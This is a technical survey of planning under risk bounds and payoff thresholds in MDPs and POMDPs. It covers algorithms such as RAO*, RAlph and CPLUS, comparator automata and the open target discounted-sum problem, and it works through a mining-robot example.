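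Khonji, Jasour and Williams, in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy under a risk bound is NP-hard even with only two steps and fully visible states. This means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each situation the planner might face corresponds to an item, and taking the risky action there adds reward and uses up part of the risk budget. For a fixed horizon, they also give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the best reward.

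Policies that choose actions at random are easier to optimise when the states are visible because, as Ayton and Williams note, linear programming can then find the best one in polynomial time. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) expresses execution risk as a linear function of such a program's variables, which are the probabilities of reaching each state at each step and taking each action there, without an earlier failure.

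Random choice can also increase the reward. With a risk bound of 2.5%, the boat couldn't commit to a trip, but it could toss a coin and go only on heads. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best random one. Ayton and Williams still prefer deterministic policies because they are easier to interpret and repeat, and others have argued that random ones are hard to carry out reliably.

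### RAO*

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues designed RAO* to find deterministic policies for POMDPs with a finite horizon and a risk bound. They tested it on restoring power supplies and on planning for autonomous science missions. Because the state is hidden, they define execution risk for beliefs:

ER(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σₒ Pr(o | b̃, a) ER(b̃ₒ)

Here r(b) is the total probability that b assigns to forbidden states. The belief b̃ is b with those states removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, and b̃ₒ is the belief after action a and observation o. The rescaling is necessary because a violation ends the run, so if the planner is still choosing actions, it must have been safe so far.

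If the mining robot uses mode 1 at once, the resulting belief is 0.9 for "mined" and 0.1 for failure, so the immediate risk is 0.1. If the robot is still running, it must be in the "mined" state, where there is no further risk, so the execution risk is also 0.1. A bound of 10% would therefore permit the policy that averages 45.

RAO* avoids examining every possible belief by building a graph of beliefs step by step, as Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, outline:

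1. Start with the initial belief. For any belief not yet explored, use an estimate of its future payoff and an estimate of its execution risk that is never too high.
2. Find the best policy in the part of the graph explored so far.
3. Follow this policy to an unexplored belief, and add the beliefs that could result from each action and observation there.
4. Remove any action whose estimated risk is already over the limit.
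5. Update the payoffs and risks from the new beliefs back to the start, and choose the best remaining actions again.
6. Stop when the best policy no longer leads to any unexplored belief.

Step 4 is valid because the risk estimates never exceed the true risk, so an action whose estimated risk is over the limit must also have a true risk over the limit. The limit for each belief depends on the risk in the plan's other branches. Suppose the total limit is 5% and two observations are equally likely. If the first branch has a risk of at least 2%, the second can have a risk of up to 8%. If further search shows that the first branch's minimum risk is 4%, the second's limit falls to 6%.

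Because of this dependence, new beliefs can overturn earlier choices elsewhere in the graph. Ayton and Williams say that RAO* may have to recompute the best policy every time it adds states, and in the worst case may go through all possible policies. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that if the search stops early, the policy it returns can be riskier than it appears.

RAO*'s designers say that it produces optimal deterministic policies, but Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne say that it doesn't always do so. Khonji, Jasour and Williams add that RAO* sometimes finds no solution even though a policy for the full horizon exists.

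Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, trades some reward for speed when the states are visible. It tests each possible history separately, so the planner can accept or reject a history without knowing the rest of the plan. The test is strict enough that a policy respects the risk bound if all its safe histories pass. Vulcan ran over ten times faster than heuristic search on large problems. On problems small enough to solve exactly, its policies' reward was typically a few percent below the best. It found a policy for a model with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes.

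### A risk bound with an infinite payoff

RAO* and Vulcan both work with a finite horizon. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to maximise the expected discounted payoff of an infinite run while keeping the probability of ever reaching a failure state at or below Δ. The constraint is still state-based, because the payoff appears only in the objective.

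Their algorithm, RAlph, is modelled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program that combines tree search with a learned evaluation of positions. RAlph explores possible futures in a search tree and uses a learned predictor to estimate the payoff and risk beyond the tree. It then solves a linear program over the tree, which gives the probabilities with which to choose the next action. The program maximises the estimated payoff subject to

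Σ x(h) · risk(h) ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over the histories h at the ends of the tree, x(h) is the probability that the policy produces h, and risk(h) is the estimated risk from there.

In one example, action a gives a reward of 1 and is equally likely to lead to failure or back to the start. Action b leads to an absorbing state with no failure. The predictor estimates a risk of 0.4 at the start and 0.1 in the absorbing state, so the estimated risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 for a and 0.1 for b. With a risk limit of Δ = 0.6, the linear program chooses a with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the robot takes a and survives, RAlph recalculates the risk allowed for the rest of the run, accounting for the risk it had assigned to the other outcomes.

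The true risk in the absorbing state is zero, so the predictor is too pessimistic there. An underestimate would be more serious, because the real risk could then exceed Δ. Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that using the predictor gives up formal guarantees, but report that the method settles on well-behaved policies in practice. The search also stops at a finite horizon and counts no risk after it, so a policy that passes the test could still fail later.

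In return, RAlph can handle much larger models. Brázdil and colleagues tested it on models with up to about 6.5 million states. They compare it with an earlier method that provides guarantees and solves linear programs over the entire model. The largest published test of that method had 752 states. They recommend the earlier method where guarantees matter most.

### Hidden states and an infinite horizon

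When the states are hidden, the horizon is infinite and the planner accepts some risk, no algorithm can solve every case. Even the question of whether any policy stays safe for ever with a probability above a given threshold α is undecidable. Any two of these three features without the third leave a solvable problem:

| Setting | Guarantee on every run | Risk of at most Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, hidden states | Solvable | Solvable, but can be very slow |
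| Infinite horizon, visible states | Solvable in at most n rounds | Solvable by linear programming |
| Infinite horizon, hidden states | Solvable with belief supports | Undecidable |

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved the undecidability in 1999. They started from a known result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can always tell whether such a machine accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. A planner that receives no useful observations faces much the same problem, because its policy is just a sequence of actions.

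Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy stays safe with probability one. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that, under any policy, the probability of staying safe forever without reaching W is zero. Some risk always remains outside W, so staying there eventually leads to a violation.

Suppose that some policy stays safe forever with a probability above α. Then there must be a finite number of steps d within which it reaches W with a probability above α. A controller with finite memory can therefore follow this policy for d steps and, once it reaches W, switch to a policy that keeps it safe.

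A computer could check all finite controllers one by one, and it would eventually find a solution if there was one. But no general method gives an upper limit on d in advance, so if there is no solution, the search never ends. The undecidability result means that no other method can always detect that no solution exists. A thesis by Wang avoids the problem by limiting the number of steps, and speeds up the search by considering only beliefs that the planner could reach on the way to its goal.

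### Learning a controller and then checking it

Chakraborty and colleagues keep the infinite horizon and accept that their method, CPLUS, will sometimes fail. CPLUS combines a planner that samples possible futures with a model checker, a program that calculates whether a system meets a formal requirement. The planner handles large problems well but gives no guarantee. The model checker can't find a policy by itself, but it can check a finite controller in polynomial time.

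The link between them is L*, an algorithm for learning a finite automaton from the answers to questions about its behaviour. CPLUS uses it as follows:

1. Query the sampling planner for the best action after various histories, and record the answers in a table.
2. Build a small controller that agrees with the table, treating histories with the same entries as equivalent.
3. Use the model checker to calculate the probability that this controller stays safe for ever. If it is above α, stop.
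4. Otherwise, obtain from the model checker a finite set of unsafe runs that shows why the controller fails.
5. Find a point in these runs where the controller and the planner choose different actions, extend the table to tell such histories apart, and return to step 2. If there is no such point, report failure.

The sampling planner maximises a discounted payoff, so Chakraborty and colleagues encode the ban as a reward of −1 for entering a forbidden state and 0 for everything else. As γ approaches 1, the expected payoff plus 1 approaches the probability of staying safe. They used γ = 0.95, which gives a violation at step 50 a weight of about 0.08. This discounting can lead the planner to make poor suggestions, and they acknowledge that tasks with long horizons may be more sensitive to it, but it can't lead to an unsafe result because the model checker calculates the real probability.

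In the worked example, a robot moves on a four-by-three grid and can see only the colour of its square. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The controller must keep the robot safe with probability at least 0.7. The first controller always moves the robot right, which takes it off the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. After one correction, the new controller moves the robot right three times and then up and down between two safe squares. The robot reaches those squares as planned with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which is above the required 0.7.

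Any controller that CPLUS returns meets the requirement. CPLUS is certain to return one if the planner's own policy is good enough and a finite controller can reproduce that policy. Otherwise, CPLUS may report failure or never finish.

In experiments with a ten-minute limit, Chakraborty and colleagues got mixed results when they compared CPLUS with Storm, which explores the possible beliefs, and Paynt, which tries controllers of increasing size. The first test used five random grids of each size, with holes in 10% of the squares. When the required probability of safety was 0.5, CPLUS succeeded on all five 5 × 5 grids, two 10 × 10 grids, one 15 × 15 grid and no 20 × 20 grids. Paynt succeeded on 19 of the 20 grids, in about a hundredth of a second or less, because a controller with no memory was usually enough. Storm explored millions of beliefs but found no useful policy on any grid.

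CPLUS did better than Paynt when the controller needed more memory. In one task, a robot had to go right 50 times and then down, without being able to tell the squares apart. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, and Paynt found none, but Storm solved the task in about a second. On a guessing game with five cards, one of them duplicated, both CPLUS and Paynt failed, while Storm found a policy with a success probability of 0.51 in 93 seconds.

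CPLUS was never the only tool to reach the required probability in the main benchmarks. Its advantage over Storm is that it produces a compact, checked controller that needs very little computation in use. It can also use Storm's policy in place of the sampling planner's suggestions. On a similar game with one of five cards missing, this reduced the controller from 118 memory states to 47 and the time from 45 seconds to 16. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running CPLUS alongside other tools, since none of the three was best on every problem.

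## Turning a payoff threshold into a condition on an augmented state

A planner can enforce a ban on forbidden states one state at a time. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a payoff threshold is different because "the whole infinite execution has to be considered". A planner can still enforce the threshold without observing an infinite execution, because a single number can hold everything about past rewards that matters for the threshold, and a shortfall always becomes certain after finitely many steps.

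### The remaining requirement

Let rᵢ be the reward at step i. A run meets the threshold t when

r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …) ≥ t

Subtracting r₀ from both sides and dividing by γ gives

r₁ + γr₂ + … ≥ (t − r₀)/γ

The left side is the payoff of the rest of the run, counted from the next step. The right side is the remaining requirement, the payoff that the run still has to earn, in the units of the next step. If xᵢ is its value at step i, then

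x₀ = t, xᵢ₊₁ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)/γ

This is the update for the remaining budget from Wachi and colleagues' lemma, with rewards in place of costs.

In the mining robot example, γ is 1/2, so every step without a reward doubles the remaining requirement. With t = 5, the requirement is 80 after four steps and 160 after five. The reward of 100 is therefore enough if the robot reaches the "mined" state after four steps but not after five, although both runs visit the same states. The belief alone doesn't determine the remaining requirement, because a failed attempt in the safe mode doubles the requirement without changing the belief.

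### When a shortfall becomes certain

Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max. The discounted return of an infinite run then lies between m = r_min/(1 − γ) and M = r_max/(1 − γ). Once the remaining requirement exceeds M, the run cannot meet the threshold, even with the largest reward at every later step. Once the remaining requirement is m or less, the run will meet the threshold whatever happens next. Between these limits, the outcome is still open.

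Every run that ends below t is lost at some definite step. If its payoff is t − ε, then after n steps

xₙ = (payoff of the rest of the run) + ε/γⁿ

The rest of the run has a payoff of at least m, and ε/γⁿ grows without limit, so xₙ eventually exceeds M. With rewards of 0 or 1 and γ = 1/2, M is 2. Even a shortfall of 0.001 then becomes certain within 11 steps, because 0.001 × 2¹¹ = 2.048, which exceeds M.

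If a run does meet the threshold, the rest of it always covers the remaining requirement, which therefore never exceeds M. So

Disc(ρ) ≥ t exactly when xᵢ ≤ M at every step i

This condition has the same form as a ban on a set of states. Each state is now a pair (s, x), where s is an original state and x is the remaining requirement, and the ban covers every pair with x > M.

Success can be harder to establish than failure. Take t = 1, γ = 1/2, and a run with rewards 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Its payoff is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, exactly the threshold. After the opening 0, the remaining requirement is 2 at every step, which equals M, so another 0 at any point would put the threshold out of reach. We therefore can't establish from any finite part of this run that it meets the threshold. By the same argument as for shortfalls, a run whose payoff is strictly above t always reaches a point where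 success is certain. A run whose payoff is exactly t may or may not reach such a point. For example, if it earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, success is certain after that step.

### "At least" and "more than"

A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can violate it. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) states that requiring a discounted payoff of at least t is a safety property, and requiring more than t is a co-safety property, for every discount factor and every rational threshold t.

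Whether the payoff must be "more than t" or "at least t" affects what a planner has to do. Suppose it must be more than 1, and a run earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. The run fails because its payoff is exactly 1, but at every step the planner could still earn another 1, so failure is never certain. A planner that only avoids states from which success is impossible could put off the extra reward for ever. "More than t" therefore requires the planner to reach an augmented state in which success is certain, just as a rule might require a robot to return to its base at some point, whereas "at least t" only requires it to avoid some augmented states.

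*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of safety from yes-or-no requirements to numerical values. A value is safe in this sense if a monitor that observes a run step by step can reject every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" after finitely many steps. Discounted sums meet this condition and the matching one for claims of the form "the value is at most v". The average response time of a system meets neither, because no finite stretch of responses affects the average over an infinite run.

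Chatterjee and colleagues were therefore right that the set of visited states cannot determine whether a run meets its threshold, and that some runs stay undecided for ever. A permanent ban on collisions also leaves runs undecided, since no finite number of safe steps confirms that a collision will never happen. The planner can still enforce such constraints because it only needs to detect violations in time, which it can do.

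### How many augmented states there are

The procedure for removing unsafe states works through a finite list, but adding the remaining requirement to the state can make that list infinite, depending on γ.

Suppose a planner can earn 0 or 1 at each step and needs a total of at least 1. With γ = 1/2, the update is x′ = 2(x − r) and M is 2. Only two open values ever occur:

| Remaining requirement | After a reward of 0 | After a reward of 1 |
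|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Threshold met |
| 2 | Lost | 2 |

Each original state therefore needs at most four copies: one for each open value, one for runs that have met the threshold, and one for lost runs.

With γ = 2/3, the update is x′ = 3(x − r)/2 and M is 3. The open values are now:

| Steps taken | Open values of the remaining requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 3/4, 9/4 |
| 3 | 9/8, 15/8 |
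| 4 | 3/16, 21/16, 27/16, 45/16 |

After the first step, every open value is an odd number divided by a power of 2. Subtracting 0 or 1 and then multiplying by 3 keeps the numerator odd, and dividing by 2 doubles the denominator. No value can therefore occur twice, and some runs stay open forever.

No method can get by with finite memory by merging some of these values. With γ = 2/3 and a free choice between 0 and 1 at each step, the rest of the run can have any payoff from 0 to 3. So for any two open values, some continuation has a payoff that meets the smaller one but not the larger. A method that merged the two would give the wrong answer for one of them.

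### When 1/γ is an integer

The first example stays finite because 1/γ is an integer. If the rewards are whole numbers and t is a fraction with denominator b, multiplying by an integer never makes the denominator larger than b. Only finitely many fractions with denominator at most b lie between m and M.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. They study comparator automata, which are finite automata (machines with finitely many memory states) that read the rewards of a run one by one and decide whether the discounted sum meets a threshold. A comparator automaton exists for every rational threshold if and only if 1/γ is an integer. When 1/γ is not an integer, some thresholds still have one. For instance, a threshold below m needs no memory.

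Their construction, put in terms of payoffs, works as follows:

1. Write the threshold in base 1/γ, as a sequence of whole-number digits that eventually repeats. For example, 1/3 in base 2 has the digits 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.
2. Start with a gap of 0. At each step, multiply the gap by 1/γ, add the reward and subtract the next digit of the threshold.
3. Store the gap together with the current position in the digits. When the digits start to repeat, go back to the start of the repeating part.
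4. Merge all gaps that are too low to recover into one "lost" state, and all gaps that are high enough to guarantee success into one "met" state.

The gap is always a whole number because every quantity in step 2 is. It contains the same information as the remaining requirement, which equals the value of the digits still to come minus the gap divided by γ. If no reward exceeds μ in size and the threshold has n digits before it starts to repeat, the number of memory states is at most proportional to μn/(1/γ − 1).

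The designer then combines the automaton with the model, so that each combined state records the state of both the process and the automaton. Bansal and colleagues do this for two-player games in which a token moves around a graph, with one player trying to raise the total and the other to lower it. Guaranteeing a payoff on every run amounts to such a game, with chance as the opponent. The goal in the combined game is to avoid forbidden states if the threshold is "at least t", and to reach a target if it is "more than t". In both cases, the running time is proportional to (V + E)μn, where V is the number of states and E the number of transitions.

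The usual alternative is value iteration, which computes the best payoff a player can ensure over one step, then two steps, and so on. Bansal and colleagues show that it can need a number of rounds proportional to V, and each round goes through all E transitions. Its running time therefore grows with V × E, or with V² × E if we include the time for arithmetic on increasingly long numbers.

They compared the methods on about 290 games derived from a standard set of logical specifications, with random weights on the transitions and γ = 1/2. The games had between 3 and more than 50,000 states. Value iteration for the best payoff solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the automaton method solved games of all sizes in this range. They also tested a version of value iteration that stops once it determines which side of the threshold the best payoff is on. Its running time varied widely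 and peaked when the threshold was close to the best payoff, whereas the automaton method took about the same time for every threshold.

Part of this advantage comes from solving an easier problem, since the automaton method checks whether a given threshold is achievable, while full value iteration finds the best achievable one. The automaton also grows in proportion to the largest reward, whereas the size of that reward hardly affects value iteration. However, the automaton method makes it easy to add other requirements. A designer can combine the same game with a second automaton that enforces a collision ban or a more complicated rule about the order of events, and solve for all the requirements together. Bansal and colleagues note that optimal solutions do not combine with such rules except in very simple cases.

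The more serious limitation is that 1/γ must be an integer. The largest such γ below 1 is 1/2, which discounts a reward ten steps away to less than a thousandth of its value. Planners usually use values much closer to 1. CPLUS, for example, used γ = 0.95, for which 1/γ is 20/19.

### Other discount factors

The threshold can be enforced even when there are infinitely many augmented states. If the planner can observe the state, it can use each original state's guaranteed value, which is the highest payoff that a policy can ensure from that state regardless of random outcomes. An augmented state (s, x) is safe exactly when x is at most the guaranteed value of s, so the planner needs only one number per original state, however many values x can take.

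The example with γ = 2/3 has one original state, whose guaranteed value is 3. If the remaining requirement is x, earning 0 now makes the next requirement 3x/2. This is safe if 3x/2 is at most 3, which means x is at most 2. Earning 1 is safe unless the run is already lost. Comparing x with 2 therefore replaces the infinite table. The planner must earn 1 when x is 9/4, but can earn either 0 or 1 when x is 15/8.

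Value iteration by itself only approximates these guaranteed values, but Bansal and colleagues show how to compute them exactly for every rational γ. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so optimal play ends in a loop, and its payoff is a fraction whose denominator cannot exceed a known bound. After enough rounds, the margin of error contains only one such fraction, which is the exact value. If 1/γ is between 1 and 2, the number of rounds grows with V plus log(μ)/(1/γ − 1). At γ = 0.95, dividing by 1/γ − 1 multiplies log(μ) by 19, which is not a serious obstacle.

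Hidden states don't change this as long as the rewards are visible, meaning the planner can always work out the reward from its action and observation. In that case, Chatterjee and colleagues calculate one guaranteed value for each of the finitely many belief supports by solving a game of the same form.

A designer who needs a finite table, perhaps to use software that accepts only forbidden states, can round the remaining requirement up after every step to the next multiple of a small amount δ. Rounding at step i has the same effect as raising the threshold by at most γⁱδ, so the total increase is at most γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 2/3 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.02, and the remaining requirement can take only about 300 values between 0 and 3. Any run that passes the rounded test also meets the original threshold, but the test rejects some runs that exceed the threshold by less than 0.02.

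### The target discounted-sum problem

Requiring a total of exactly t, instead of at least t, leads to a problem that has remained unsolved for over a decade. In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) define it as deciding, given a rational discount factor γ and rational numbers a, b and t, whether there is an infinite sequence of a's and b's whose discounted sum is exactly t. They credit the question to Jean-François Raskin, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on guaranteed payoffs.

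We only need to consider sequences of 0s and 1s, because shifting and rescaling the numbers turns any other case into this one. The question is easy to answer for some discount factors. If γ is at least 1/2, every total from 0 up to the maximum is possible, so the answer is yes for any t in that range. This covers γ = 2/3, even though the remaining requirements never repeat in that case. If 1/γ is an integer, only finitely many remaining requirements are possible, so a computer can check them all.

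The difficult cases are those such as γ = 2/5. Here the largest possible total is 5/3, and the remaining requirement must never leave the range from 0 to 5/3. A 0 is possible only if x is at most 2/3, and a 1 only if x is at least 1. There is never a choice, and a value strictly between 2/3 and 1 is a dead end. Following the forced moves from t can lead to three outcomes:

- **A repeat.** From t = 25/21, the moves are 1, then 0, and the remaining requirement is 25/21 again. Repeating 1, 0 for ever gives the exact total, so the answer is yes.
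- **A dead end.** From t = 3/2, the remaining requirement goes through 5/4, 5/8, 25/16 and so on, with growing denominators. After twelve steps it is 6445/8192, or about 0.79, so the answer is no.
- **Neither.** The remaining requirement could keep changing for ever without reaching a dead end. The answer would be yes, but the search would never stop to report it.

Boker, Henzinger and Otop can recognise every case that ends in a repeat, because once the denominator starts to grow, it never stops and no value can recur. They can also detect every dead end by running the search until it gets there. Nobody knows how to distinguish a search that will go on for ever from one that has not yet reached its dead end. For γ = 2/5, it isn't even known whether any rational t leads to an endless search.

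A small restriction on when a planner can earn rewards can turn an easy case into a hard one. If γ = 2/3 and the planner can earn a reward only at every other step, the effective discount factor between opportunities is 4/9, which is below 1/2 and is not the reciprocal of an integer.

The target problem affects planning when rewards are hidden. Suppose a planner is in one of two situations and never receives an observation that distinguishes them. An action with weight w gives a reward of w − t(1 − γ) in one situation and the negative of that amount in the other. Over an infinite run, the constant t(1 − γ) has discounted sum t, so if S is the discounted sum of the weights, the payoff is S − t in one situation and t − S in the other. To guarantee a payoff of at least 0 in both, the planner has to make S equal t exactly. Boker, Henzinger and Otop use an automaton with this structure, and Chatterjee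 and colleagues point out that computing guaranteed values with hidden rewards is at least as hard as the target problem. They add that a planner can still work with estimates that are never too high. Its guarantee then remains valid, though it may reject some policies that meet the threshold.

Several other questions are at least as hard, so an algorithm for any of them would solve the target problem too:

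- **Several requirements at once.** Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, list checking several objectives together in an MDP, and checking whether payoffs reach given thresholds with given probabilities.
- **Games with several players.** Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, proves the same for deciding whether a game with discounted payoffs has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a stated range. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.
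- **Automata with a choice of runs.** One question is whether an automaton that computes discounted sums gives every input a value of at least t. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *QuAK*, describe it as open when the automaton may process the same input in several ways, and as solvable in polynomial time when it may not. *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) links this open question to another about automata that assign values to whole sets of inputs.

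Boker, Henzinger and Otop show that a solution to the problem would also answer a question in pure mathematics, namely which rational numbers are left if one starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and repeatedly removes the middle fifth of every remaining interval. The resulting set, which corresponds to γ = 2/5, is a variant of the Cantor set, which is built by removing middle thirds.

The problem is hard only because a sequence's total might equal t exactly. If no sequence has a total of exactly t, then after some fixed number of steps every sequence is clearly above or below t, and a computer can check all the possible beginnings of that length. Bertrand and colleagues still described the problem as open in September 2026, although they solved a version in which a random process generates the sequence. No solution to the original problem seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

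### How different the techniques are

The statement that thresholds require "very different techniques" fits the methods available in 2017. *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* (Bansal, 2020) describes the same divide in the wider field of checking numerical properties of systems. Most algorithms had one phase that analysed the system's structure as a graph and another that calculated costs numerically. The phases were so different that programs had to run them one after the other. Bansal developed comparator automata to combine both in a single graph method, which works for discounted sums if and only if 1/γ is an integer.

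The two kinds of constraint still differ under most discount factors used in practice. A planner that enforces a ban stores a set of safe states, while one that enforces a threshold stores a number for each state and compares the remaining requirement with it. Both then block every action that could lead out of the safe region. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm is an ordinary planner restricted in this way, much like a planner with a shield.

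The horizon matters more here than they suggested when they called the kind of constraint the more important difference from RAO*. Over k steps with two possible rewards per step, the remaining requirement can take at most 2ᵏ values at the end, whatever γ is. A threshold over a fixed number of steps with visible rewards is therefore a ban on finitely many augmented states, those where the last step has passed and the remaining requirement is still above zero. RAO* could in principle search such a model without modification. The obstacle would be the model's size, since 20 steps with γ = 2/3 can produce about a million different totals.

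## Guaranteeing a payoff on every run and then maximising the average

Many policies can meet the same payoff threshold, and their averages may differ widely. With a threshold of 5, the mining robot could sense the ore type at once and average 25, but another policy that also earns at least 5 on every run averages 37. Chatterjee and colleagues call the search for the policy with the highest average, among those that meet the threshold, guaranteed payoff optimisation. The average only has to come within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, but every run must earn at least t.

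Before the planner acts, the method computes the guaranteed value of each belief support. This requires analysing the whole model, because the threshold applies to every possible run. During the run, the planner uses these values to rule out unsafe actions and searches among the rest for the highest average payoff.

### Chance as an opponent

The guaranteed value F(B) of a belief support B is the highest payoff that a policy can ensure when the current state may be any member of B. Like any guarantee that must hold on every run, it depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are.

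The planner can therefore treat chance as an opponent who always picks the worst possible outcome. If B′ is the support after action a and observation o, the guaranteed values satisfy

F(B) = max over a of min over o of [ r(B, a) + γ F(B′) ]

where o ranges over the observations that could follow and r(B, a) is the reward for taking a in any state of B. This is the ordinary equation for the best average payoff with a minimum in place of the average over outcomes. There is one equation for each support that the planner could encounter, and the equations have only one solution. If two solutions differed by at most D at any support, the right-hand sides would differ by at most γD, so D would have to be zero.

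Value iteration solves the equations by starting with an estimate of f₀(B) = 0 for every support and improving it in rounds:

fᵢ(B) = max over a of min over o of [ r(B, a) + γ fᵢ₋₁(B′) ]

After i rounds, fᵢ(B) is the payoff that the planner can guarantee over the next i steps. For the mining robot, the estimates settle after three rounds:

| Situation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
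| Ore of unknown type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Ore of known type | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ore mined | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Final or failure state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of 25 for ore of unknown type comes from sensing. Modes 1 and 2 guarantee nothing, and the safe mode guarantees only half as much as sensing, because if it fails, the robot is back where it started, one step later.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given threshold is EXP-complete, so every correct method needs exponential time on some models. They expect most practical models to be easier, since a planner can usually encounter only a small fraction of the possible supports.

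### Stopping the calculation early

For the mining robot, value iteration reaches the exact solution after finitely many rounds. Chatterjee and colleagues state that it always does, but this is not true in general. If a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 1/2, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, ..., which approach 2 without ever reaching it. In such cases, the planner needs Bansal and colleagues' method to find the exact value.

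The planner can still guarantee the payoff if it uses estimates that are too low instead of the exact value. If no reward is negative, fᵢ(B) never exceeds F(B), because rewards after the first i steps can only add to the payoff. The estimates also rise from round to round. If rewards lie between 0 and R, after i rounds no estimate is more than γⁱR/(1−γ) too low. With R = 1 and γ = 0.95, every estimate is within 0.001 of the true value after 200 rounds.

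Negative rewards make early stopping unsafe. Suppose every action gives a reward of −1 and γ = 1/2, so that every run has a payoff of −2. The estimate is 0 at the start and −1 after one round, both too high. A planner that stopped after one round would accept a threshold of −1, which no run can meet.

The remedy is to add a constant c to every reward so that none is negative. This raises the payoff of every infinite run by c/(1−γ), so the threshold is raised by the same amount. The same runs then meet the threshold, and the same policies have the best averages. In the example, adding 1 makes every reward 0 and changes the threshold from −1 to 1. The planner then correctly rejects it.

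### Which actions are allowed

While it acts, the planner keeps track of its belief support B and its remaining requirement x. An action a is allowed if

r(B, a) + γ F(B′) ≥ x for every support B′ that could follow

A policy guarantees the threshold exactly when it takes only allowed actions. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose a policy might take an action that fails the test. Then for some possible B′, the next remaining requirement, (x − r(B, a))/γ, is greater than F(B′). No policy can guarantee more than F(B′) from B′, so at least one run falls short of the threshold.

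They are sufficient because the next requirement after an allowed action is at most F(B′). If the planner takes only allowed actions, the remaining requirement therefore never exceeds the guaranteed value, which is at most M, the largest payoff that any run can have. A run whose remaining requirement never exceeds M meets the threshold.

As long as x is at most F(B), the action that gives the maximum in the equation for F(B) is allowed. So if t is at most the guaranteed value of the initial support, the planner has an allowed action at every step.

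The same is true if the planner uses estimates fᵢ from value iteration with non-negative rewards, provided that fᵢ is at least t for the initial support. The action that produced fᵢ(B) guarantees at least x with fᵢ₋₁ as the estimate for the next step. Since fᵢ is never lower than fᵢ₋₁, the action also passes the test with fᵢ. Arbitrary underestimates would still be safe, but they might leave the planner without an allowed action.

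To apply the test, the planner can store a limit for each support B and action a, equal to r(B, a) + γ min F(B′), where the minimum is over the supports B′ that could follow. It allows the action whenever x is at most this limit. For the mining robot facing ore of unknown type, the limits are 25 for sensing, 12.5 for the safe mode and 0 for modes 1 and 2.

### Solving the mining robot

Suppose the robot must earn at least 12. At the start, x = 12, so it may sense the type or try the safe mode, whose limit is 12.5. If the safe mode fails, the requirement doubles to 24, which the paper once misprints as 25. Only sensing is then allowed, because its limit is 25. After sensing, the robot needs 48 and can guarantee 50 by using the correct mode. Its payoff is then 12.5, just above the required 12.

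Under the best policy, the robot tries the safe mode once. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and yields a payoff of 50. If it fails, the robot senses the type and gets 12.5, so the average payoff is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 35.

With a threshold of 5, the requirement is 5 at the start, 10 after one failure and 20 after two. The robot may therefore try the safe mode twice before it has to sense the type. This policy averages 37, and its worst case is 6.25. Other thresholds work in the same way:

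| Threshold | Best policy | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Use mode 1 at once | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | Try the safe mode up to three times, then sense | 3.125 | 37.4 |
| 5 | Try the safe mode up to twice, then sense | 6.25 | 37 |
| 12 | Try the safe mode once, then sense | 12.5 | 35 |
| 25 | Sense at once | 25 | 25 |

Even a tiny positive threshold lowers the robot's average payoff by more than 7.5, because it rules out mode 1. Raising the threshold from there to 5 reduces the average by less than 1 more.

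These policies depend on more than the robot's belief. With a threshold of 5, the robot should try the safe mode after one failure and sense the type after two, although its belief is the same both times. If a policy based only on the belief ever used the safe mode, it could use it any number of times in a row, and some runs would have a payoff below 5. The only belief-based policy that meets the threshold is therefore to sense the type immediately, which gives an average payoff of 25 instead of 37.

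Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the threshold, then some policy that uses only the belief and the remaining requirement meets it and achieves the best average of all the policies that do.

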